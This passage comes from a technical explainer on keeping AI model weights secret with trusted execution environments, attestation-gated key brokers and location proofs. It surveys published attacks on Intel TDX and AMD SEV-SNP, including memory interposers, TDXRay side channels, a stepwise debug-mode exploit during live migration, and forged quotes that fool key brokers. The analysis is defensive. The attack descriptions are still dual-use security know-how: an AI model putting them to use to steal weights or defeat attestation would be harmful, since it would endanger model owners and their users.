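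OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. The publicly downloadable demonstration and tests prove less. The demonstration runs the broker and the workload together in one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests check the protocol's logic against invented root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

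If a developer's code passes all 91 tests, it follows the protocol. The developer has to run a separate test on a particular server to learn whether that server can keep the weights secret. Even then, Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

### CoreWeave's framework

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced its Zero Trust AI Framework in October 2026. CoreWeave says the framework's six parts together minimise how much customers have to trust the company. The announcement describes most of them in the present tense. Customers can keep their encryption keys in their own key system, including one at another cloud, and they decide when CoreWeave's support staff can access their machines. A customer's key service can require an attestation from CoreWeave's hardware before releasing any keys.

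The part called "Zero In-Use Access" is still a plan. CoreWeave intends to offer NVIDIA's confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between them, including on Rubin servers due in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to start with selected machines that customers rent whole and extend the protection to Kubernetes later.

A CoreWeave customer can withhold the key until a server shows that it started the right software, much as in NIST's prototype. Once the key arrives, however, the weights are readable in memory that no TEE protects, and the customer again relies on CoreWeave's controls over its own staff. Customers should ask CoreWeave whether confidential mode is switched on for the specific machines they are renting.

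### When the controller picks the wrong site

In the earlier three-site example, a false label led the controller to send the closed model to the new GPU cloud. Suppose the same thing happens, but the owner has encrypted the weights and keeps the key service on its own machine. The new cloud receives a terabyte of encrypted weights and starts the loader, which requests the key.

The site's servers have no protection against their administrators, so they can't produce a valid quote, and CryptoValid is false. If they had TEEs but ran outdated firmware, PlatformAllowed would be false instead. The broker refuses to release the key in either case. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* makes refusal mandatory whenever the evidence doesn't match the policy. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the operator should then see an attestation denial with a reason code.

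The weights stay secret, but the model can't start without the key. The developer pays $192 an hour for eight idle servers, though for most owners of secret weights an outage is better than a risk of theft. Kubernetes may keep restarting the pod or send its replacement to the same site, because the label hasn't changed. An engineer has to correct the label, or the developer can program the controller to treat a refused key request as a 0 in the eligibility matrix.

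The broker won't catch every misplacement, though. In that example, a contract required the bank's model to stay in the private data centre. If a false label sends the model to the large public cloud, and that cloud has genuine TEEs running the approved loader, all four terms of the release condition are true. The broker then releases the key, which breaches the contract. To prevent this, the owner would have to add the contract's restriction to the key policy, for example by listing the processors that may receive that model's key.

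### When the approved code is the problem

A loader with an approved hash gets the key even if it has bugs. NVIDIA says its design doesn't stop vulnerable inference code, applications that log their users' data, or a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider. Such an image threatens the customer's data rather than the weights, but a malicious image supplied by the customer could threaten the weights in the same way.

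For this reason Pattern Labs and Anthropic want each party to be able to read the loader's source code. But if one party compiles the program alone, it could add code that isn't in the source the others read. A reproducible build lets the others detect this by compiling the same source and checking that they get an identical file. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files.

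Old versions of the loader are a subtler danger. Suppose the owner releases a repair for a security hole in its loader but forgets to remove the old version's hash from the key policy. An attacker who controls a server can then start the old loader in a genuine TEE, receive the key because the old hash is still approved, and use the hole to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve the previous measurements so that they can undo a faulty update. That is sensible for ordinary faults, but the measurements of a version with a security hole must not stay on the approved list.

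### When the key broker fails

An attacker who controls the broker can bypass the release condition, because the broker evaluates it. They may not need direct access to the key, since adding the hash of their own program to the approved list is enough. The log would then show an ordinary release to an approved workload. RAND's SL3 requires several people to approve each new copy of the weights. It would make sense to apply the same rule to changes in the key policy, since changing one line can have the same effect as making a new copy.

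Storing encrypted weights at many sites makes such a break-in worse, because the attacker needs only one copy and can take it from the site with the weakest storage security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners not to protect too many copies with the same key, which limits how much an attacker can decrypt with one stolen key.

The broker can also stop working. Servers that have already loaded the model keep running, but no new ones can start. This may go unnoticed on a quiet day, but after a power cut every server at a site requests the key at once, and none can serve customers until the broker is working again. Expired certificates and unannounced firmware updates can also keep servers from starting, because a machine that passed its checks yesterday may fail them today. Running several brokers reduces the risk of a broker outage but gives attackers more targets.

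A working broker doesn't guarantee service either, because the provider can still switch off the machine or block its network.

### Taking access back

OPAQUE says that a builder can withdraw access if the conditions change, and NVIDIA's failure list includes an emergency shutdown of key release. Refusing further key requests is easy and stops any new server from loading the model, but it doesn't affect a server that already has the data key and the decrypted weights in memory. A model server may run for weeks, so the weights could stay in use until somebody restarts the machine.

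An owner could shorten this by writing the approved program to request permission again every hour and erase the weights if the broker refuses. Any broker outage longer than an hour would then shut down every running copy, so the owner has to decide how much reliability to give up for faster revocation.

Hourly permission also depends on the program being able to run. The provider controls when a virtual machine gets processor time, so a hostile provider can freeze the machine before the erasure starts. The frozen memory stays encrypted, which is enough if the owner is revoking access over an unpaid bill. But if the owner is revoking access because somebody has found a way to read that kind of TEE, the provider can keep the machine frozen until it has used that method to read the memory. Changing the key afterwards protects only new copies, because a thief who has the old data key and the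 old encrypted file can still decrypt that file.

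## Attacks by the machine's operator and proof of where the machine is

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers showed how to steal secrets from TEEs with inexpensive parts. Both groups used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, to watch or alter the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The company that owns a server can open the case at any time, so these attacks matter a great deal to a model owner that doesn't fully trust its host.

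### Three attacks with cheap hardware

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the first attack, Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company built the other two, WireTap and TEE.fail.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type and TEEs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4; Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Reading and changing memory protected by SGX |
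| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4; Intel SGX | Theft of a key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of an Intel attestation key and, on AMD, of an application's signing key |

SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It still matters for TDX because the quoting enclave that signs TDX quotes is an SGX program.

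KU Leuven gives the price of the Battering RAM device. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out theirs with secondhand equipment and hobbyists' tools. Of the three attacks, TEE.fail affects the newest machines, because it works on the DDR5 memory that current servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

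TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access to the server, according to Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The machine's operator has that control, but a burglar normally would not. Schneier's article says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes, and up to 45 for WireTap. Any of these would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

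### Why the memory encryption leaks

The processors in these attacks use deterministic encryption, in which the same input always produces the same output. If *m* is a piece of data, *a* is its address in memory and *K* is the key, the processor stores

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*).

As long as *K* stays the same, writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext *C*. Someone watching the memory can't read the data but can see that it has repeated.

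Repeated encrypted values can reveal a secret when a program handles only a few possible values. Many programs that sign messages, for example, look up entries in a small table, and their secret key determines which entries they look up. An observer who has learned what each entry looks like when encrypted can recognise the entries as they recur and work out the key from their order. WireTap and TEE.fail both work this way.

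Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so the same data looked different each time. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel gave this up to expand the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't fix existing chips with a microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions), so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

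Battering RAM instead uses an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can use one to reach data stored under the other. Intel says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against this kind of attack. An integrity check can detect altered memory, but it doesn't stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic. AMD's Zen 5 chips hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but Chuang and colleagues got around that by reading the memory traffic directly.

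All three attacks target the server's main memory. None reads the GPU's memory, where the weights are held most of the time, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can get the weights without reading GPU memory.

### What a thief can do with one key

In the chain of certificates behind an Intel quote, the processor's own key certifies the key that signs the quote. TEE.fail extracted the processor's key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest status. With that key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own signing keys and sign any report they liked. According to the Ritual employee's post, they produced a quote with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at the highest level.

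Suppose a thief does this to a secondhand server in a garage and then asks a developer's key broker for the key to its weights. All four terms of the release condition that Li and colleagues wrote down are true:

- **CryptoValid:** the signatures lead back to Intel, which doesn't know about the theft and hasn't revoked anything.
- **PlatformAllowed:** the certificate shows current firmware, and the thief writes that debug mode is off.
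- **ApplicationAllowed:** the thief copies the approved loader's measurements into the report.
- **BindingMatches:** the thief includes the broker's nonce and a public key of their own.

The broker encrypts the data key with the thief's public key and sends it to the garage. The thief still has to find a way to contact the broker and get a copy of the encrypted weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic deliberately allowed weaker security for the encrypted copy.

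One stolen key is enough to deceive any broker that accepts every genuine Intel processor, so a developer can keep all its servers in a well-guarded building and still lose its weights to a machine it has never used. Intel can revoke the certificate once somebody reports the theft, but the release looks normal in the broker's log.

AMD's chips keep their attestation keys in a separate security processor, and TEE.fail did not extract them. But in May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which a cloud operator could carry out without sending a technician to the machine. The attack runs unauthorised code on the security processor, then extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

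### A GPU attestation from another computer

A GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU answered the verifier's nonce, but not which computer the GPU is in. The verifier normally relies on the processor's quote for that, because the quote covers the software that checks the GPU and connects to it.

If the attacker can forge the processor's quote, the two reports are no longer reliably connected. The attacker can pass the nonce to a GPU in a different computer and present its genuine answer as their own machine's. Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a tool for running containers in TDX. Their system passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a chatbot's web interface and a programming notebook without TEE protection.

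An attacker could deceive a developer's broker in the same way. The broker would receive valid reports for a processor and eight GPUs and release the key, and the weights would end up in ordinary memory that the attacker can read. NVIDIA's factory keys would still be secure, so replacing the GPUs or revoking their certificates wouldn't solve the problem.

### TDXRay

An operator can also learn secrets using only software, without opening the case or stealing a key. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this from the position of a hostile hypervisor. Even under TDX, a hypervisor manages a virtual machine's memory and shares the processor's caches, which are small stores of recently used data. It can block access to parts of the memory to see which part the virtual machine tries to use next, and time its own requests to find out which 64-byte blocks are in the cache.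 Together these methods give a detailed record of where the virtual machine reads and writes.

That record can reveal a user's prompt. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into words and word fragments and looks up a number for each. The tokenizer usually runs on the main processor, and which memory locations it reads depends on the text. Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts from a single recording, and the results were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. A GPU's confidential mode can't prevent this, because the leak happens before the GPU starts work.

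The attack on the tokenizer doesn't reveal the model's weights. The other experiment is more worrying for a model owner, because it recovered a secret key from an older AES implementation that uses lookup tables. The loader in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design also holds a secret key and may use AES to decrypt the weights. An owner should therefore make sure the loader uses the processor's built-in AES instructions, which don't need these tables.

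Software can fix the known leaks. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text, and it handled Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with an acceptable slowdown. They also suggest having the virtual machine watch for the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses that the attack causes. In November 2025, they told Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies about their findings.

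Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that developers can mitigate this kind of attack by following Intel's guidelines for writing software. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) gives similar advice and says that the study found no new vulnerability in AMD's products, because all the techniques were already known and out of scope. Developers of the serving software therefore have to close the leak themselves, and a single library with careless memory accesses can reopen it.

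### Whether "out of scope" is a good answer

Both companies also consider the interposer attacks out of scope. Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering, when an attacker has physical access. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

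This is a fair answer for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's guards and wants protection from a hacked hypervisor. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, so a random attacker can't walk in with an interposer.

The two companies' replies in effect concede that their TEEs don't protect a model owner from theft by the provider itself. If the provider's management orders the theft, which is the case Habryka and Anthropic argued about, the thief controls both the guards and the kernel. The hardware then adds perhaps $1,000 and an hour's work to stealing something worth billions. The replies also confirm that the TEEs fail RAND's first condition for SL4.

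The remaining protection is the provider's reputation. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze argues that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense, because a single whistleblower could destroy the company. That risk is a real deterrent to an interposer attack, which several people would know about. It is a much weaker deterrent to a lone engineer using a software attack, and it may not work at all against a secret government order, which employees can't legally reveal.

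Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control. A model owner that follows this advice has to find out where each machine is.

### The same report from any building

An ordinary attestation proves what a machine is running but not where the machine is. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual employee points out that anyone can start that firmware on a TDX server in a basement. The resulting attestation looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign anything that ties the processor to Google's buildings.

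A TDX quote includes an identifier unique to the processor, so the verifier can tell which chip it is dealing with, but it needs another source to find out who has the chip. The location tags that schedulers use can't prove this either, because somebody has to enter them correctly.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a method called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines evidence from Intel with evidence from the cloud provider, whose servers record their start-up in a TPM. On a server the customer rents whole, it works like this:

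1. The provider issues a certificate for the server's TPM. In effect, this is a signed statement that the chip is in one of the provider's data centres.
2. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The physical TPM stores the hashes.
3. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match the approved ones. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key, which ties the virtual TPM to that server.
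4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX report.
5. The verifier sends a nonce and receives two quotes, one from TDX and one from the virtual TPM. It follows one chain of certificates to Intel and the other to the provider. Then it checks the nonce and the hash of the public key, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both quotes.

The main attack this should prevent is a relay, in which a dishonest operator runs the confidential virtual machine on its own premises and forwards all the TPM requests to an honest server in, say, Google's data centre. Comparing measurements doesn't detect this, because two servers with identical software produce identical hashes. But the server at Google would have to run altered software to answer requests from outside. That would change its hashes, so its TPM would no longer let it use the signing key.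 If the operator answers with a different TPM instead, the key won't match the hash in the TDX report.

Rezabek and colleagues list five other attacks that can each form part of a relay: forging a TPM quote, hiding a mismatch between measurements, intercepting messages, substituting a certificate or key, and running a tampered virtual TPM. They prove mathematically that DCEA is as secure as an ideal TEE that could attest its own location, even if the attacker controls all the host's software.

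That proof assumes nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made this possible. A thief with a stolen Intel key could rent an uncompromised server from the approved provider and use its TPM to answer the nonce. They could then forge a TDX report with matching measurements and the right hash. None of the five steps would catch this, because the verifier never checks whether the processor in the TDX report belongs to the provider. Checking it against a list of the provider's processors would close the gap.

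### The Google Cloud prototype

Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud because it was the only one of the five providers they compared that offered everything they needed. DCEA works in two settings there. A customer can rent a whole server and install its own hypervisor, which an outsider can check using the physical TPM. Or the customer can rent an ordinary confidential virtual machine and leave the rest to Google. The evidence is weaker in the second setting because it depends on Google running the hypervisor and virtual TPM honestly.

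| Step | Virtual machine run by the provider | Whole rented server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| TDX quote | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparing measurements | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Sum | 0.55 seconds | 1.85 seconds |

The paper's total of roughly 0.6 seconds matches only the first column. The team measured the slow TDX quote on a local server, and the description of the TPM tests mentions both Google and the French provider OVH, so the figures for a whole rented server at Google may be different. The delay hardly matters for protecting weights, since the broker would run the check once, before the server loads the model, which takes much longer.

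Availability is a bigger obstacle. AWS, which hosts much of Claude's inference, did not offer TDX when Rezabek and colleagues compared the providers. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime registers that DCEA compares with the TPM's record. On Azure, a layer of Microsoft software sits between the hardware and the virtual machine, so the two sets of measurements cover different components. The design also needs providers to certify which building each TPM is in.

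DCEA explicitly assumes that the provider tells the truth about its buildings and doesn't attack its own servers, since the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. DCEA therefore protects against a middleman who claims to use Google's data centres while running a server at home, but not against Google itself, which could certify a TPM in a laboratory or attach an interposer to a properly certified server.

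Checking the server's measurements helps against one kind of dishonest operator inside the right building. If somebody on a rented server replaces the hypervisor with one that spies on virtual machines, as TDXRay does, the measurements change and the verifier can reject the server. But the approved hypervisor must itself be harmless, and the verifier can judge that only if the hypervisor's source code is available.

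### Lists of known machines

A simpler approach is to keep a list of trusted processors. The key broker reads the processor's identifier from its attestation and checks that it is on the list. This works even against a forged quote, because Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from. Someone who extracts a key from a server in a garage can't pass that server off as one in a data centre. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) compares several ways to make such a list.

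| Method | Who vouches for the machine | TEEs covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider, with a key that AMD certifies | AMD SEV-SNP | Intended only for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Designed for Intel's identifiers |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Relies on that organisation's physical security |
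| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Machines with a readable chip identifier | Somebody has to verify each machine |

In TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors, and the verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation. The organisation can withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for Intel or AMD. TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check in tests on machines at Google and Azure. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

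Intel's version has become easier to use. The Ritual employee complained in the post that its software had not shipped, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel includes it with its attestation tools. Intel's version also allows recovery from a theft, because resetting the server gives it a new identifier that no longer matches the old endorsements.

According to the post, AWS signs the attestations for its Nitro system itself, and Azure issues certificates that show a virtual machine is running in Azure. Google had no such signature for ordinary confidential virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on one. A signature from AWS or Azure reassures customers who worry about impostors, but it gives no added assurance to a developer who distrusts the provider itself.

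The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to avoid relying on the provider's word. Its members verify a machine's location and record it in a shared register, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. At the time of the post, only the most basic level was in operation, in which human witnesses confirm who controls a machine. This is hard to do for thousands of servers, and a witness can't guarantee that nobody will open the machine later.

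A frontier developer could do something similar for itself. It rents large numbers of servers for years at a time, so its own staff could visit each site, record the processors' identifiers and put them in the broker's policy. Each replacement processor would then need another visit or a trusted report from the host. The developer would have less freedom to send work wherever there is room, but a key stolen from any unlisted machine would be useless.

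Many blockchain companies used to accept any machine with a valid attestation. According to the post, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

### Limits on distance from signal delay

A verifier can also estimate how far away a machine is without asking its owner. It sends a nonce from a known place and measures the time until a signed reply comes back. No signal travels faster than light, so the machine that signed the reply can be no farther away than

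*d* = *cT* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and *T* is the time for the round trip. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. If a reply reaches Frankfurt after 4 milliseconds, the signer is at most 300,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 600 kilometres away.

A dishonest operator can make a machine seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Slow networks also make it seem farther away, because signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run in a straight line. A machine in the right place may therefore fail the test, but a distant one can't pass unless its signing key is kept somewhere else.

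Signing also takes time. A TDX quote took about 50 milliseconds on Google Cloud, and that delay would make the distance limit 7,500 kilometres, which is too large to distinguish a machine in Germany from one in Canada. A better system would request the quote first and then time a much faster signature, made with a key that the quote ties to the TEE.

Even a good delay measurement gives only a rough area for a machine's location. A circle with a radius of 600 kilometres around Frankfurt includes Paris, Prague and Amsterdam, so placing a machine inside it doesn't prove that the machine is in Germany. Measurements from several cities can narrow the area to where their circles overlap, but not to a single building. A thief could set up in an office across the street from the data centre, and the delay would be almost the same. Rezabek and colleagues dismiss existing delay-based methods as too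 noisy and imprecise for their purpose.

The method also measures the distance to the signing key, not to the weights. A thief who has extracted the key can leave a small computer near the verifier to answer the challenges while the model runs on another continent. Delay is therefore most useful for checking a cooperative provider's records, for example when a server listed in Virginia never replies quickly enough to be on the East Coast.

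### Machines in a customer's building

Location evidence helps least when the model runs on the customer's own premises, as Claude now can. A list of processors or a delay measurement may confirm that the server is in the right building, but the customer controls that building. Unless the supplier posts a guard there, no data centre guard will stop the customer's technicians from reaching the memory slots.

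Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify such machines if they had tamper-evident cases and kept records of intrusions, and they compare this to Apple's checks on its own servers. The key broker could then refuse any machine whose case has been opened. But a running server has the decrypted weights in memory, so a tamper alarm must erase them, or at least cut the power, before the intruder can attach anything.

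## What fails when a workload moves to another provider

When a model owner visits a data centre, lists its processors and calculates the expected hashes, the evidence applies only to that site. If the workload moves, how much of this work the owner must repeat depends on the kind of move.

In live migration, a provider moves a running virtual machine from one of its physical machines to another without shutting it down. The program keeps everything in its memory, and users notice a short pause at most. Moving to a different provider normally requires a restart, in which the owner shuts the model down and starts a new copy at the new provider from the encrypted file. The owner always knows about a restart because it has to arrange one, but it may never learn of a live migration, since the provider starts it and the virtual machine takes no active part.

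### How TDX moves a running machine

Providers use live migration to replace hardware and update firmware without breaking their promises about uptime. With an ordinary virtual machine this is fairly simple, because the hypervisors at both ends can read its memory and copy it across. Intel's TDX shuts the hypervisor out of that memory, so version 1.5 of the TDX module added a way for the hypervisor to carry data it can't read. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, describe the main steps:

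1. Before the virtual machine first runs, the provider assigns it a migration agent. The agent is a small confidential virtual machine of its own, which Intel calls the Migration Trust Domain (MigTD).
2. To start a move, the provider creates an empty virtual machine on the destination server, with an agent of its own. The two agents check each other's attestation against a migration policy, which lists the acceptable settings and the oldest acceptable firmware.
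3. If both ends pass, the agents exchange session keys that the TDX modules have generated.
4. The source's TDX module encrypts the virtual machine's memory piece by piece. The hypervisors carry the pieces to the destination, where the other module decrypts them and checks that nobody has altered them. The virtual machine keeps running and changing its memory, so the source has to send some pieces more than once.
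5. The source stops the virtual machine and sends the state of its processors, along with the memory that changed last.
6. The destination starts the virtual machine, sometimes before all of its memory has arrived.

Intel requires that only one copy of the virtual machine runs at any time.

According to Wang's 2021 talk for Intel, *TDX Live Migration*, the modules transfer the virtual machine's memory, processor state and settings. The talk doesn't list GPU memory, so a server with its weights in eight GPUs would probably have to reload them. Live migration can still expose the weights, because the loader keeps the data key in the virtual machine's memory. An owner may also run its key broker in a confidential virtual machine, and that broker holds the keys to every copy.

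An owner can tell from the attestation whether a virtual machine allows migration. In *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) explain that the attestation report contains a "migratable" setting and a hash that depends on the assigned migration agent, so a verifier can reject an agent it doesn't recognise.

A review of TDX 1.5 examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration. One allowed the host to forge an attestation. The host created a malicious virtual machine with a malicious agent, which gave the host the session key. The host then exported the machine, decrypted the data, replaced the measurements with those of an approved machine and imported the result. After that, the TDX module signed reports containing the false measurements.

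The original design was circular because an owner judged the agent by the attestation report, but the report's accuracy during a move depended on that agent. Intel changed the module so that the report always shows the agent at the destination, which lets a verifier spot a malicious one.

### CVE-2025-30513

Google and Intel examined the code again for five months in 2025. Live migration and another new feature had added 34,862 lines to the TDX module. The team read the module's interfaces by hand, used Google's Gemini to help with the analysis, and built a toolkit for testing attacks on a real TDX server.

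A security audit by Google and Intel found five vulnerabilities in TDX. Four leaked memory from the TDX module, and the fifth, CVE-2025-30513, exposed the entire contents of a virtual machine to a hostile host. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* reported 35 further bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

CVE-2025-30513 exploited the fact that TDX can create a virtual machine in two ways. It can build a new one, which may have debug mode on, or import one from another server, which may not. In debug mode the host can read everything. Swidowski and colleagues mixed the two procedures:

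1. The host starts to import a virtual machine whose settings have debug mode off. It floods the processor with interrupts, which make the TDX module pause partway through and hand back control.
2. During the pause, the host calls the command for building a new machine, with debug mode on and a deliberate error in a later setting.
3. The module switches debug mode on, reaches the error and stops, but doesn't undo the change.
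4. The host resumes the import. The module has already checked the debug setting and doesn't check it again.
5. Because debug mode is on, the module lets the host read the key that decrypts the incoming data.

The altered copy can't run because it has no virtual processors, but the host only needs the key to decrypt the memory and build a working copy from it.

A host can do this on one server by acting as both source and destination. If it starts a migration and never finishes it, it can keep reading the original machine's memory while the machine runs. So a migratable machine was at risk even if its provider never moved it. The host could also wait to do this until the owner had checked the attestation and sent its secrets.

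Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks the build command once an import has begun. It sent updated modules to its customers between September and December 2025 and disclosed the flaw in February 2026. The fix is in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the five vulnerabilities against its customers.

Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to check that their attestation reports showed migration switched off until every server had the fix. Even then, a careless migration policy could let a provider move a virtual machine to a server with old firmware. Owners of model weights have little reason to allow migration, since a model server can reload its weights from the encrypted file.

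### More TDX flaws in August and November 2026

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 11 August 2026 describe several new flaws in TDX firmware. A hostile host could use them to bypass attestation checks, read restricted registers or decrypt protected memory. The flaws affected all of Google's TDX virtual machines, and Google had already updated its servers.

One of the advisories behind that bulletin (Intel, 2026) covers module versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16. These include the versions that fixed CVE-2025-30513, so an owner whose key policy still accepted version 1.5.24 had to raise the policy's minimum version again.

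Owners can easily choose the wrong minimum. Flashbots, a company that operates TDX servers, gave module version 1.5.25 and new microcode in its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) as the remedy for two August advisories other than Intel's advisory on version 1.5.28. An owner that copied 1.5.25 into its policy would still accept servers with the flaws in the 1.5.28 advisory. Sometimes the right minimum isn't available yet. For an information leak in Xeon 6 processors, Intel (2026) released a microcode update in August but was still planning the recovery process that updates attestation to distinguish patched from unpatched servers.

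In November, a flaw in the migration agent became public. Swidowski and colleagues had not reviewed the agent because it wasn't ready. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) describes the flaw as an authentication bypass by spoofing, so it undermines the step in which the two ends check each other. Intel scored it 9.3 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for CVE-2025-30513 (Intel, 2026). An attacker needs administrative control of the server, which the cloud provider has. OffSeq found no evidence of attacks and no public exploit code.

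### From the owner's cluster to a cloud with AMD processors

An owner can't use live migration to move a model to a different kind of processor, because the destination has to be a similarly configured TDX server. The owner has to restart the model instead.

Suppose a one-terabyte model starts in its owner's cluster, on Intel servers with TDX and NVIDIA B200 GPUs. It moves first to a cloud that has the same GPUs but uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The owner runs the key broker on its own machines throughout.

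The owner's reference measurements for the Intel servers cannot be used at the new site. AMD's basic report has no runtime registers to compare, and the new provider supplies different virtual firmware, which changes the launch hash even if the owner's software stays the same. The owner can calculate the new hash only if the provider publishes enough about that firmware. The reference values for the GPUs still apply because NVIDIA supplies them.

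Minimum firmware versions don't carry over either. In February 2025, Google Cloud told customers to look for bootloader version 4, SNP firmware version 24 and microcode version 219 in their attestation reports because of a flaw it had discovered in AMD processors. An owner can't derive these numbers from its Intel policy, so it also has to follow AMD's advisories.

One of those advisories concerns Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains how it works. When a server starts, its firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route data between the processor and memory. A provider can install firmware that skips this step and then reroute the security processor's writes. The security processor then reports success without having set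 up the table that protects virtual machines from the host. The host can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

The attack worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD has published firmware updates, and Google Cloud has applied a fix to its servers. An owner moving a workload to a smaller cloud provider would have to check that the provider had also applied a fix.

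The key policy now needs a rule for AMD machines. If the owner keeps the Intel rule as well, the broker releases the key whenever

*R*_Intel ∨ *R*_AMD

is true, where *R* is the full release condition for each type of machine and ∨ means "or". An attacker can therefore choose whichever type is easier to break. The owner should delete the Intel rule once the old cluster has shut down. While both sites are running, it can give each its own data key and its own encrypted copy, so that it can cut off one site without affecting the other. Separate keys can't contain a theft, though. Both copies hold the same weights, so a thief needs to break only one site.

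The owner also has to verify the machines' location again. It knew where its own machines were because its staff had installed them, but at the new cloud it has only the provider's word. The owner's list of approved processors includes none of the new ones. Data Center Execution Assurance doesn't work with SEV-SNP, so the owner has to rely on a signature from the provider or send someone to inspect the machines.

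Users' connections are another weak point, because a move usually gives the service a new address. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection. With all seven, an attacker could show a user a genuine server's attestation while the user's data went to a compromised server. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

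The move splits the audit logs between the owner and the provider. The owner keeps the broker's log, which continues without a gap and so shows every key release at both sites. Records of who entered the building or logged in to the host now belong to the provider, which decides how much to share and how long to keep them. To trace a copy of the weights from its key release to its deletion, the owner has to match entries from both logs. This is easier if each copy has an identifier that appears in both and if the owner collects the provider's records before the contract ends.

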